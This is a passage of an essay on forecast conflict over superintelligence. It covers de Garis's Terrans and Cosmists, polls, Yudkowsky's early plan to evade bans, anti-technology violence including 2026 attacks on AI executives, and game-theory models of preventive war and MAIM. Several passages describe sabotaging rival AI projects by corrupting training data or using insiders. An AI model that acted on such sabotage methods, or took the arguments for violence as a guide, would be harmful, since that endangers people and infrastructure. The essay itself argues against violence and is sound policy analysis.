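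If Geraci is right about the believers, Cosmists who thought they were building a god might fight harder than engineers merely protecting an industry, since people have often killed and died for religions. That would strengthen one part of de Garis's argument. But Geraci's comparison with Japan counts against a worldwide division. In Shinto, objects as well as people can have spiritual power. Japanese factory workers once brought flowers to ceremonies for new industrial robots, and the Japanese have generally welcomed robots into public life. De Garis, who had lived in Japan for eight years, also expected it to resist a ban on artilects, though to protect its exports.

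### The camps and the opinion polls

Polls from 2025 and 2026 look much closer to de Garis's first estimate, that 10% of people would be Cosmists, than to the votes at his lectures. In the autumn of 2025, a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. In January 2025, 60% of British adults in a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI supported a ban on AI more intelligent than humans. Both organisations want restrictions, and the wording of a question can change such figures considerably. But the AP-NORC poll of October 2026 was consistent with these results, with far more Americans thinking AI was developing too fast than too slowly.

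Few of the people in these majorities are Terrans in de Garis's sense. A Terran rejects artilects permanently, because the only way to keep the risk at zero is never to build them. People who want proof of safety first would accept superintelligence if they got that proof, and CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it. De Garis left out this middle position when he called the choice binary.

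The polls hardly cover the Cyborgs. The closest evidence is a Pew survey from March 2022, in which 56% of Americans thought the widespread use of brain implants to improve thinking would be bad for society and 13% thought it would be good. De Garis was apparently right that the Cyborgs would be unpopular, though disapproving of implants is very different from wanting to kill the people who have them.

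Committed Cosmists are rare too, even among people who build AI. De Garis defined a Cosmist as someone who accepts the risk of human extinction in order to create artilects. Dario Amodei of Anthropic comes close to this definition, since he said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going very badly with AI, and his company kept building it. But leaders like Amodei justify their work by saying that it might cure diseases or that leaving it to less careful rivals would be dangerous, and by the autumn of 2026 several of them were asking for a slowdown. Hardly any of them say, as de Garis did, that one artilect would be worth a trillion trillion human lives.

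The issue also hasn't created parties of its own. In October 2025, Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, formerly Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until it was safe and had strong public support. They agree on very little else, and such alliances make it harder for either American party to become the party of the Terrans or the Cosmists.

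There have been isolated attacks on AI companies, but no large group has armed itself to stop or defend superintelligence. The present division is more like the one in the 2001 draft than the one in the 2008 paper, with a worried majority facing a few rich and capable builders. Such a majority does not need a coup if governments respond to it. In the draft, the serious danger came after the ban, when the most determined builders moved to countries that did not enforce it and other governments had to decide how far to pursue them.

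## Organised opposition and political violence

In 2000, Yudkowsky published a plan for reaching the Singularity, which he expected many people to oppose once they understood it. Most of the plan is about software, but parts cover how the public and governments would react and how the builders should respond.

### A plan for a hostile public

He thought "a substantial fraction of the population" would react badly, some because the Singularity contradicted their moral principles and others because they had learned their reactions from *Star Trek*. Nobody was yet organising against him, and he hoped to keep it that way. He worried about the reactions of company heads, Greenpeace, politicians, television preachers and truck drivers who had lost their jobs, among others.

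The easiest course was for almost nobody outside the technology world to hear of the idea, while rich supporters in Silicon Valley paid for the work, volunteer programmers did it, and politicians left them alone. He thought this was probably impossible, because the idea was so powerful that "if we don't spread it, someone else will". For the same reason, he saw little point in toning it down to avoid a panic. Introductory articles could be gentle, but opponents would accuse the builders of plotting the end of humanity whatever the more advanced web pages said.

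He therefore planned the publicity in stages. The movement would first recruit programmers and donors, and he guessed that one reader in a thousand would become a useful helper. It would then try to win over Silicon Valley. It would approach the general public last, and only when necessary or when it could withstand a public fight. He thought it might be best if the Singularity could arrive without ever becoming a question of public policy.

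He told writers not to say anything they disbelieved, but he let them leave out the most shocking parts. He advised them to stay vague about what superhuman minds would do, so that readers wouldn't feel cheated if they later learned that he expected those minds to rebuild the Solar System molecule by molecule. He would also let readers get enthusiastic about the benefits before they heard about the risks, though he thought it unethical to use that enthusiasm to persuade them there were no risks. Many readers would probably have felt cheated anyway, because the part left out was what affected them most.

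He doubted that the United States would pass a complete and enforceable ban on AI research unless the Singularity became a major public issue. He thought disclosure rules and bans on government funding were more likely. If a law became too inconvenient, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China, so he wanted copies of the work in several countries. He also wanted the programmers to be able to switch to anonymous, encrypted collaboration. "In short, we may need to go underground," he wrote. His only suggestion for dealing with opponents who broke the law was to work where the police could be trusted to protect the staff.

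He thought it reasonable to evade the law because he feared that nanotechnological weapons would destroy humanity if AI came too late. People who believe that delaying AI could kill everyone are unlikely to accept that regulators have the right to delay it.

The note he added after July 2000 made much of this obsolete. Under the new plan, a small private team would write the AI without volunteers or a new industry, and the older strategy became a fallback. A small team would also have attracted less attention, but he did not withdraw his prediction about the public.

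Yudkowsky was right that the idea would spread and that many people would dislike it, but he overestimated how easily AI developers could escape a ban. A few programmers could have taken their code to Australia, but the leading companies now depend on data centres worth billions of dollars, which a government can find and inspect. The argument that a ban would only move the work overseas has held up better, and President Trump makes a version of it about China. Yudkowsky himself later changed sides, calling in *Time* magazine in March 2023 for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs.

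### Kaczynski, Joy and the Extropians

In 1999 the obvious example of a violent opponent of technology was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", a former mathematics professor who carried out 16 bombings between 1978 and 1995, killing three people and injuring 23. In *Beyond Misuse*, the terrorism researcher Veilleux-Lepage (2026) says Kaczynski targeted computer scientists, geneticists and airline executives as representatives of a system he blamed for destroying people's autonomy. The three people he killed were the owner of a computer shop, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist, none of whom worked on AI.

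Kaczynski's manifesto, which *The Washington Post* published in 1995 after he offered to stop killing if it did, includes a passage on intelligent machines. He argued that people might gradually hand over so many decisions to machines that they would become too dependent on them to switch them off. Kurzweil quoted the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Bill Joy read it there before he noticed who had written it. One of Kaczynski's bombs had seriously injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, and Joy thought he could easily have been the next target. He called the bombings murderous but admitted that the passage had some merit.

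In *Wired* in April 2000, Bill Joy argued that humanity should stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but he feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would allow small groups to cause destruction on a similar scale with knowledge alone. He also feared that the products of these technologies might copy themselves. He proposed that governments verify compliance and that scientists swear an oath not to work on the most dangerous projects. His model was the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons, which led to an international treaty in 1972.

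The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme, which shows how hard such treaties are to verify. Joy recognised that verification would be even harder for research that companies carry out for profit. But he had shown that a person could take Kaczynski's argument about machines seriously and conclude that the world needed treaties.

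Some transhumanists still saw Joy as an enemy and a neo-Luddite, although he had cofounded one of the world's largest computer companies. At an Extropy Institute conference in San Jose in June 2001, the artist Natasha Vita-More announced a Progress Action Coalition to defend new technologies. *Techies vs. Neo-Luddites* (Angelica, 2001) reported that the coalition's opponents ranged from Joy to Greenpeace, the Green party and the activist Jeremy Rifkin's foundation.

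Greg Burch, a Houston lawyer and vice president of the institute, thought direct conflict with such groups was unavoidable. He said Extropians did not want to force their plans on anyone, but their belief in individual autonomy was "fundamentally incompatible" with the limits that religious conservatives and parts of the left wanted to impose. This is a reasonable defence of someone who wants to alter her own body, but it works less well for someone building a machine that might kill his neighbours, because they have not agreed to the risk.

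Vita-More preferred open debate. She told Angelica that worries about corporate control, modified crops and pollution were "valid to a degree", though she thought the opposing groups relied more on ideology and fear than on knowledge. The audience seems to have been less patient, applauding when Robert Bradbury said that opponents of these technologies had the blood of billions on their hands, meaning people new medicine might have saved. A psychiatrist advised the opponents to get therapy.

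Bradbury's remark offers the opposing side the same kind of reasoning that de Garis gave his Terrans, who would kill millions to save billions. If delay means billions of deaths, an enthusiast could also persuade himself that force was justified. The Extropians, however, started a pressure group. They were most immediately worried that environmentalists and opponents of abortion had allied behind a bill to ban human cloning. The House of Representatives passed a version that July, but the Senate never did, and the dispute remained an ordinary political one.

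### Hughes's forecast of apocalyptic violence

By 2012 the sociologist James Hughes thought violent confrontation was becoming more likely. Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist who had helped lead the World Transhumanist Association, classed belief in the Singularity as a form of millennialism, the expectation that a sudden transformation will soon replace the present world with a far better one. Geraci had found similar religious patterns in books on AI, but Hughes was more interested in politics and traced this expectation to the Enlightenment's belief in progress as well as to religion.

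Hughes pointed out that many believers expected the Singularity to arrive whatever governments did, much as a prophecy is supposed to come true whatever people do, and that many expected well-connected technologists like themselves to be among those it saved. He called Yudkowsky's institute the "messianic" version, because a few programmers hoped to build a machine that would protect humanity. Believers usually reply that they argue from evidence, that people rather than God would cause the event, and that nobody would take revenge on unbelievers. Those differences are real, but Hughes's political point still holds, because people who think the whole future depends on the next few years may find it hard to compromise, wherever they got the idea.

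Hughes mainly feared opponents of transhumanism. Some American preachers and broadcasters had begun to include transhumanism in their accounts of the end of the world. Tom Horn, a retired minister, claimed that Satan would use the new technologies to create hybrids of humans and demons. The radio host Alex Jones told his listeners that a global elite wanted to make ordinary people obsolete. In a 2010 Pew survey, 41% of Americans expected Jesus to return by 2050. Hughes thought the number of believers mattered less than whether small groups among them decided that ordinary laws no longer applied.

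In 2011 a loose alliance of anarchist groups in Europe and Latin America took up Kaczynski's cause. Hughes reports that the groups claimed attempted bombings of nanotechnology laboratories in Mexico and Switzerland and attacks on scientists in several other countries. He also lists the 2012 shooting of an Italian nuclear executive. The groups' manifesto named Peter Thiel and the Singularity Institute among dozens of targets. Veilleux-Lepage counts 13 attacks by one Mexican group on universities between 2011 and 2013, and adds that the group claimed to have killed a biotechnology researcher.

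Hughes concluded that apocalyptic groups, religious and secular, would probably turn on transhumanists as the anarchists had. He wondered why so few believers in the Singularity had attacked laboratories, since many of them thought careless AI research could kill everyone. He thought this was because they had not grown up with guns, saw computers as their way to change the world and seldom lived near people who agreed with them.

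Later research partly supports Hughes. *Stop the Machines*, by the political scientist Lubrano (2025), describes anti-technology extremism as a set of ideas shared by movements that are otherwise hostile to one another. Its followers see modern technology as a single system that nobody can reform, so they want to destroy it. They expect a coming apocalypse, act alone or in small cells, and still draw on Kaczynski's arguments. But Lubrano finds them among insurrectionary anarchists, extreme environmentalists and eco-fascists, not chiefly among the Christian groups that worried Hughes. He considers them a fringe that ordinary police and intelligence work can contain.

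### Protest within the law

Most organised opposition to AI up to late 2026 has been peaceful. Campaigners have collected signatures for a pause and a ban, lobbied legislators and marched outside company offices. In September 2025 protesters went on hunger strike outside Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. Members of the group Stop AI have illegally but nonviolently blocked OpenAI's doors and accepted arrest.

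The most effective opponents have been local residents who don't want a data centre nearby. Veilleux-Lepage cites the research project Data Center Watch, which counted $98 billion worth of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between March and June 2025. Many delayed projects may still go ahead, so the lasting effect is smaller. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large project after residents objected to its demand for water and power.

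Residents who oppose data centres fit the forecasts of conflict before superintelligence only loosely. They object to higher electricity bills, noise and the use of scarce water, and would object just as much if nobody had thought of superintelligence. Their campaigns might still delay it, because the companies developing AI need the data centres.

The success of organised opposition also matters for predictions of violence. Veilleux-Lepage argues that grievances are most likely to turn violent when people suffer a definite harm and believe every lawful remedy has failed. He thinks AI makes this more likely because technology changes faster than courts and legislatures can respond, and because people refused a benefit or a job by a computer system may not be able to find anyone who made the decision. They may then blame whoever is visible, such as a chief executive or a councillor.

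He says industry lobbying, including a campaign for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, is one reason people might think lawful remedies have failed. But in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that ban from a budget bill. Together with the votes against data centres, this suggests that American opponents of AI still have lawful ways to win.

Governments and companies could weaken that incentive by treating critics as suspects. Krištopaitytė (2026) reported one such project in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. According to MLXIO's *AI Hatred Sparks New Threat Label*, a summary of reporting by *WIRED*, American agencies have produced more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports discussing hostility to technology as a security threat. The agencies have real attacks to investigate, but a category broad enough to include a union meeting or a planning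 objection would not help them find the next attacker. Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage both warn that heavy-handed policing could confirm what extremists already tell their recruits.

### Attacks and threats in 2025 and 2026

The most serious incidents happened within one week in April 2026. On 6 April somebody fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre in his district less than a week earlier. A note under the doormat read "No Data Centers".

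Four days later, according to the federal complaint that Veilleux-Lepage cites, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw an incendiary device at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He then allegedly walked to the company's headquarters and told security staff he intended to burn the building and kill anyone inside. Investigators say he was carrying a list of AI executives, board members and investors with their home addresses. They also found online writings warning that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

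Prosecutors charged the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's CEO with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty (Ellis, Elinson and Li, *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, *The Wall Street Journal*, 2026). In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and new details about the man's mental health came out in court (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The allegations were still untested at that stage.

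Other incidents are harder to classify. Two days after the attack on Altman's home, police arrested two people over a shot allegedly fired towards the same property, but the suspected offence was negligent discharge of a gun. On 15 April a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The incident ended without violence or an arrest. Ellis and colleagues also found police records of several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. The previous November, OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a former associate of Stop AI, a group that says it is committed to non-violence.

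Nobody has published a complete count of attacks over AI, but in April 2026 Veilleux-Lepage put the number of alleged attackers at "less than a handful". Threats are more common but less informative, because many people who make them don't intend to act. AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) describes a man who threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters while talking to its chatbot, apparently as a joke after its answers had annoyed him. Because police raided his home, a tally of police responses would include him.

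Broad definitions can inflate the figures too. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* mentions the Zizians, a small group that grew out of the Californian movement around Yudkowsky's writings, in its discussion of anti-technology extremism. Some members feared AI, but investigators have linked the group to the deaths of a landlord, a border agent and a member's parents, none of whom built AI. In September 2025 protesters in Nepal burned a data centre in Kathmandu during an uprising over corruption and unemployment. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group, notes that the building was not an AI data centre, but thinks data centres could become symbolic targets if people blame AI for unemployment.

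The known attacks over AI are far less frequent than those of a sustained campaign, and no organisation appears to be directing them. For comparison, the FBI estimated in February 2002 that two radical networks, the Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front, had together committed more than 600 criminal acts since 1996, about eight a month, and caused more than $43 million in damage. De Garis expected assassination and sabotage shortly before the war he forecast, but he imagined extremists backed by large political parties.

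Hughes's forecast has come only partly true. People have begun to attack the builders of AI and their supporters, but the known suspects don't come from the religious groups he described. If the allegations in the Altman case are correct, the suspect's fear of extinction was much closer to the fears of Hughes's transhumanist acquaintances, whose restraint had puzzled him.

### Whether dire forecasts encourage violence

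The Altman case is the best evidence that forecasts of extinction can encourage violence. Someone who believes that a few named people are about to kill everyone may think that killing them is self-defence. Veilleux-Lepage treats this fear separately from anger over jobs or surveillance because the harm has not happened yet. A person who fears extinction must therefore rely on somebody's forecast. Veilleux-Lepage also suggests that scholars who accuse AI developers of endangering humanity, and say that governments have failed to stop them, may be supplying a moral argument for blaming individuals. Extremists in the animal rights movement used a similar argument to justify attacks on researchers.

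A false belief can also have this effect. In the spring of 2020, people in several countries set fire to mobile phone masts because they wrongly believed that 5G signals were spreading Covid-19.

The main evidence on the other side is how few serious attacks there have been. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival. If that holds for the country, nearly 200 million American adults share the worry. Prosecutors have accused one of them of a serious attack that seems to follow from it. The warnings had also been public for years by then. In May 2023, almost three years before the attack on Altman's home, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Decades of warnings about climate catastrophe have likewise led to blockades and some sabotage,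 but very few attacks on people.

This shows that such forecasts hardly ever lead to violence by themselves, but they may still make a difference. If a forecast raised the number of attackers from one to five in a population of 200 million, no opinion poll could detect the change, but the extra attackers could do serious harm, as Kaczynski did acting alone.

The accused man's history also suggests other explanations. His mental health may have mattered more than anything he read about AI. He may also have had a model from outside the AI debate. The *Journal* reported online messages in which he called for "Luigi-ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in December 2024. In an Emerson College poll a week after that killing, 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 called it at least somewhat acceptable, so a young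 man could have found encouragement to attack a chief executive without reading any forecast about superintelligence.

Predictions of job losses frighten people too, as well as predictions of extinction. The Soufan Center found that calls to destroy data centres before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common messages in online discussions opposing them. The heads of AI companies have also predicted mass job losses. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports the view that describing AI as both disruptive and inevitable can make people desperate. That is plausible if Veilleux-Lepage is right about lawful remedies. People who hear that AI may kill everyone unless governments act can join a campaign, but hearing that nobody can stop it implies that campaigning is useless. So far the evidence is expert judgment and a few cases,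 since nobody has compared how people behave after hearing each message.

The organisations that issue the gravest warnings have generally tried to separate those warnings from violence. After the attack on Altman's home, many groups critical of AI or worried about its risks distanced themselves from the attack and from violent protest, according to The Soufan Center (2026). Such statements may have little influence on a lone attacker, but they deny him the approval of people he might have hoped to impress and make it harder for a violent group to recruit openly.

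Keeping quiet about the risk is no longer practical. Yudkowsky's point that someone else will spread the idea is stronger now than in 2000, because AI companies spread it themselves. Silence would also deprive voters of a warning that might be correct. Whether a forecast frightens an unstable person doesn't affect whether it is true.

The case for violence is weak even for someone who accepts the most alarming forecast. Several companies in the United States and China are building advanced AI, and each could replace a murdered executive within days. An attack would also make peaceful campaigners look dangerous just when most of the public agrees with them. Only governments can stop every leading company in a country, by law at home or by force abroad.

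## Arms races and preventive attack between states

In 1993, Vinge expected work on superintelligence to continue even if every government was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that every advance in automation brings economic, military and even artistic advantages, so forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Vinge's argument gives a frightened government a good reason to continue its own research, but the government can still try to stop research abroad, by agreement or by force. Leaders who accept the argument will expect their rivals to refuse or break any agreement, so force may look like the only alternative to racing.

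### Gubrud's arms race

In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, explained how such a race could end in war. The paper is mainly about molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build products atom by atom, including weapons and self-copying machines. He thought that "artificial general intelligence" could lead to much the same dangers even without nanotechnology. He used the term for AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a person. He seems to have coined the term, which is now usually shortened to AGI.

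In 1997 there was no arms race, because nobody was close to the goal. Gubrud expected one to start when the goal seemed about five years' work away. Reaching it slightly earlier would cost a great deal more, so even the state that spent the most would probably lead by a few years at most. During those years, its leaders would have to decide whether to use their advantage to stop competitors from catching up.

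Strategists call an arms race unstable if a country can gain a real advantage by surging ahead, and a crisis unstable if a country can gain one by striking first. Gubrud thought self-copying factories would make both unstable. If a factory can copy itself every fifteen minutes, a country that starts an hour after its rival is four doublings behind, with one sixteenth as many factories. Every country would therefore want to start first, preferably in secret. In the most advanced case, the build-up could run out of raw materials within a day.

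In Gubrud's scenario, the crisis would come when the rival forces met, with vast numbers of small weapons sharing the same oceans and orbits. The weapons would be so close together that a surprise attack could destroy many of the victim's before the order to fire back reached them. A weaker country that had armed in secret might feel compelled to use its lead before losing it, and an established power to attack a gaining competitor before being overtaken.

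Gubrud did not expect nuclear weapons to lose their effect immediately. He doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal, and he thought a country that was falling behind might protect itself by building many more warheads. But he thought cheap deep shelters and huge numbers of interceptors might eventually let one side survive a nuclear war. He found it implausible that any country would gain so large a lead, but he considered the fear of it the most compelling reason to expect an arms race.

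Gubrud thought that relying on people had limited the Cold War arms race, and that AI that could replace them would remove those limits. Engineers made mistakes and needed rest, and some people resisted being sent to war.

Nobody has built a self-copying factory, so the fifteen-minute doublings can't be used to predict the coming years. But a milder form of the argument applies to AI research. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) note that a small initial lead could grow much larger if capable AI helps its owners develop better AI. Leaders who believe this will worry much more about being six months behind in AI than in tanks or aircraft.

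### Why promises may not prevent a war

Gubrud's account doesn't explain why the two sides wouldn't make a deal. Wars are expensive, so both should prefer an agreement that gives each roughly what it could expect from fighting. The political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons in 1995 why states might still fight. They may misjudge each other because they hide their strength and determination, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement, which is called the "commitment problem". *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, argues that both create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, and that the commitment problem is the more important.

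*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why a state might attack an opponent that is growing stronger. To avoid a war now, a temporarily weak state must promise its stronger opponent a share of future benefits. Once it is stronger, it may want to break the promise, and it certainly will "if the shift in the distribution of power is sufficiently large and rapid". The opponent foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage. This can happen even if neither government is aggressive or dishonest today. De Garis's Terrans would strike first for the same reason.

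Powell's mechanism also applies to Gubrud's scenario of crowded oceans. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain, Powell showed that a first-strike advantage works like a rapid shift in power, because a state that doesn't strike gives the advantage to its opponent.

A simple case shows how little it may take to make a declining state attack. A rising state and a declining state divide something valuable, such as influence over a region, once now and once later. The later division matters *w* times as much as the present one. The rising state would win a war with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> now and *p*<sub>2</sub> later, and the winner keeps everything from then on. A war at either time does damage *c* to the declining state.

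If the declining state fights now, it can expect (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 + *w*) − *c*. If it keeps the peace, the most it can get today is everything, which is worth 1. Later the rising state will offer only just enough to avoid a war, which is worth *w*(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) − *c*. The declining state therefore prefers to fight now, even if its rival offers it everything today, when

*w*(*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>) > *p*<sub>1</sub>

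The declining state's losses from war cancel out because it bears them whether it attacks or waits. If it waits, the rising state knows that the declining state wants to avoid a war and lowers its offer by the amount of those losses.

Suppose the future counts five times as much as the present and the two sides are evenly matched today, so *w* is 5 and *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.5. The declining state prefers war if its rival's chance of winning will rise above 0.6. Suppose also that superintelligence would raise that chance to 0.95, and that without it the chance would stay at 0.5. The declining state would then prefer war if it thought its rival had more than about a 22% chance of getting superintelligence, so it could prefer war even while thinking the rival most likely won't get it.

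### Timing, targets and nuclear weapons

The example gives the declining state a single chance to act, whereas real governments can usually wait for better evidence. A president who thinks superintelligence is fifteen years away can leave the problem to a successor. Waiting is dangerous only if the last stage of development could be too quick or too well hidden to notice. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete experience of it, which would make war less likely. They argue that a state would be much more likely to risk war if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

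Rendall and colleagues point out that intelligence agencies cannot count AI the way they count missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. A government might therefore miss a real breakthrough or go to war over one that never happened.

The example also assumes that a victory is permanent, but a raid on a data centre would not end a rival's project for good. The rival may have copied its programs elsewhere, hidden a second project or kept enough chips to rebuild. A strike with a one-in-five chance of stopping the work has a fifth of the expected benefit of one that is certain to succeed. But poor odds deter an attacker only if the attempt is expensive, as Karl Mueller, a researcher at RAND, notes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), and some ways of attacking AI projects cost very little. Dispersing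 a project may therefore discourage missile strikes but not hacking.

Nuclear retaliation changes the calculation. The damage from war cancels out only if the declining state would still gain by fighting later. If it wouldn't, it will give in, and peace then spares it the damage. In the example, when a war does damage equal to everything at stake today, the probability the declining state must assign to superintelligence before it prefers war rises from 22% to 33%. When the damage is twice that, or a third of everything at stake in both periods, the state never prefers war, even if it is certain that superintelligence is coming. A nuclear war would almost certainly do more damage than that.

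This reasoning assumes that defeat would be bearable. Patell and Guest use "trampling" for what foreign governments might fear most, that the United States would use powerful AI to threaten their countries' survival. A government that expected this, or expected a rival's AI to kill everyone, might consider the risk of nuclear war worth taking. The United States accepted such a risk in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, although the missiles did not threaten it with conquest.

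Fearon himself doubts that AI would shift power between nuclear states very much. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even a superintelligent system could not free its owner from the threat of retaliation. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment, through thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse, and the defender could add decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, since a desperate state could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities. North Korea is fairly safe from invasion despite its tiny economy. If Fearon is right, *p*<sub>2</sub> stays close to *p*<sub>1</sub> when a nuclear state's survival is at stake, and the main reason for a preventive war disappears.

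His argument is strong for any AI that resembles present systems but less certain for superintelligence, because he sets aside some of the powers people attribute to it. He admits, for example, that he has no answer to a machine that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. Rendall and colleagues liken people speculating about a superintelligence's abilities to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This uncertainty may worry a defence ministry even though it is not evidence that a disarming strike is possible.

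### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Governments have faced a similar choice about nuclear weapons since the 1940s. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of the German programme in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea. Israel also bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran.

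None of the countries whose nuclear sites were bombed had a nuclear weapon. American officials considered attacking China's programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, when China had a few bombs, but neither country attacked. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from 1945 to 1949, although a few prominent people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening war. Timing also played a part here, because American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb several years later than it came.

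This record suggests that states readily sabotage the programmes of weaker rivals but very seldom bomb those of strong ones. It is less reassuring about the risk that states will attack because of mistaken beliefs about a rival's programme. Germany was nowhere near building a bomb when Norwegian commandos destroyed the heavy-water plant at Vemork in February 1943. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely over weapons programmes that no longer existed.

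Attacks have also tended to delay a programme rather than end it. After the Israeli raid of 1981, Iraq started a larger secret effort. A delay may still be enough for a government that expects to catch up in the meantime. A large data centre is probably easier to find than a secret enrichment plant, since it needs as much electricity as a city. But it may also serve hospitals, banks and millions of ordinary customers, so destroying it would look more like an attack on the whole economy.

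A nuclear arsenal does not deter every conventional attack. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and damaged nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the two countries were already at war, and Ukraine could not have disarmed Russia.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of preventive attack could be a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it, in which case everyone might die. Other states would therefore disable the project before it was finished, and a government that foresaw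 this would not start one. They called this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

An attacker would begin with espionage. It could then use insiders or hackers to corrupt the training data or secretly sabotage the training, so that the finished AI performed poorly. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that bombing would probably be unnecessary and that defence was impractical. Putting a data centre underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would not keep out a disloyal employee.

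*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments keep the standoff stable by making clear how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that nobody attacks a harmless commercial service by mistake. The threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspectors. The paper rejects a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities it would forbid, and because a treaty without verification or enforcement would be ineffective.

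If the threat of preventive attack works, a government gives up the race before its rival has reason to fight. But AI improves gradually, and a training run for a customer-service program may look much like one for something far more dangerous, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it. If either condition fails, one side may think it can get away with building superintelligence, or the other may attack because it can't tell whether its rival is doing so.

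Secrecy also makes deterrence harder. Hendrycks and colleagues value covert sabotage because it causes little diplomatic trouble. But a company that mistakes it for an ordinary software fault will repair the fault and carry on, so the sabotage delays the project without deterring anyone. In his chapter, Mueller points out that the victim state, too, can hardly deter an attacker who expects to remain unidentified. He adds that retaliation in kind may not frighten a state that is losing the race, since it might gladly sacrifice its own weaker AI project to cripple the leader's. An earlier commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), examined the MAIM proposal directly.

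The balance could also deteriorate as security improves. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) favours deterrence over racing but warns that AI-driven surveillance may make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. If AI projects also became resistant to cyberattacks, states could stop them only with missiles, and any threat to do so would be a threat of open war.

Other critics want to rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the idea of resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, arguing that the United States should make its AI industry robust enough to survive an attack. This does not require persuading a rival of anything, but the owner must pay for the protection before any attack,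 and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected.

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could solve the commitment problem by convincing other countries that it would not trample them even if it could. A public promise would be weak evidence, because the gains from breaking it might far exceed any damage to America's reputation, and because power may change what leaders want. They think credible restraint would be very hard if everyone was certain that America would gain overwhelming power, but more feasible if a rival doubts that such power is possible, that America will get it, or that America would use it to destroy other countries. A rival that gives each of these an even chance, and treats them as independent, would put the danger at 12.5%. That is well below the 22% in the worked example, so even modest reassurance might be enough.

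### What leaders believe

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash (2025), gives the most direct estimate of the danger. They compare three scenarios and consider the probability of preventive war low in absolute terms. They also conclude that a state is more likely to start a war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

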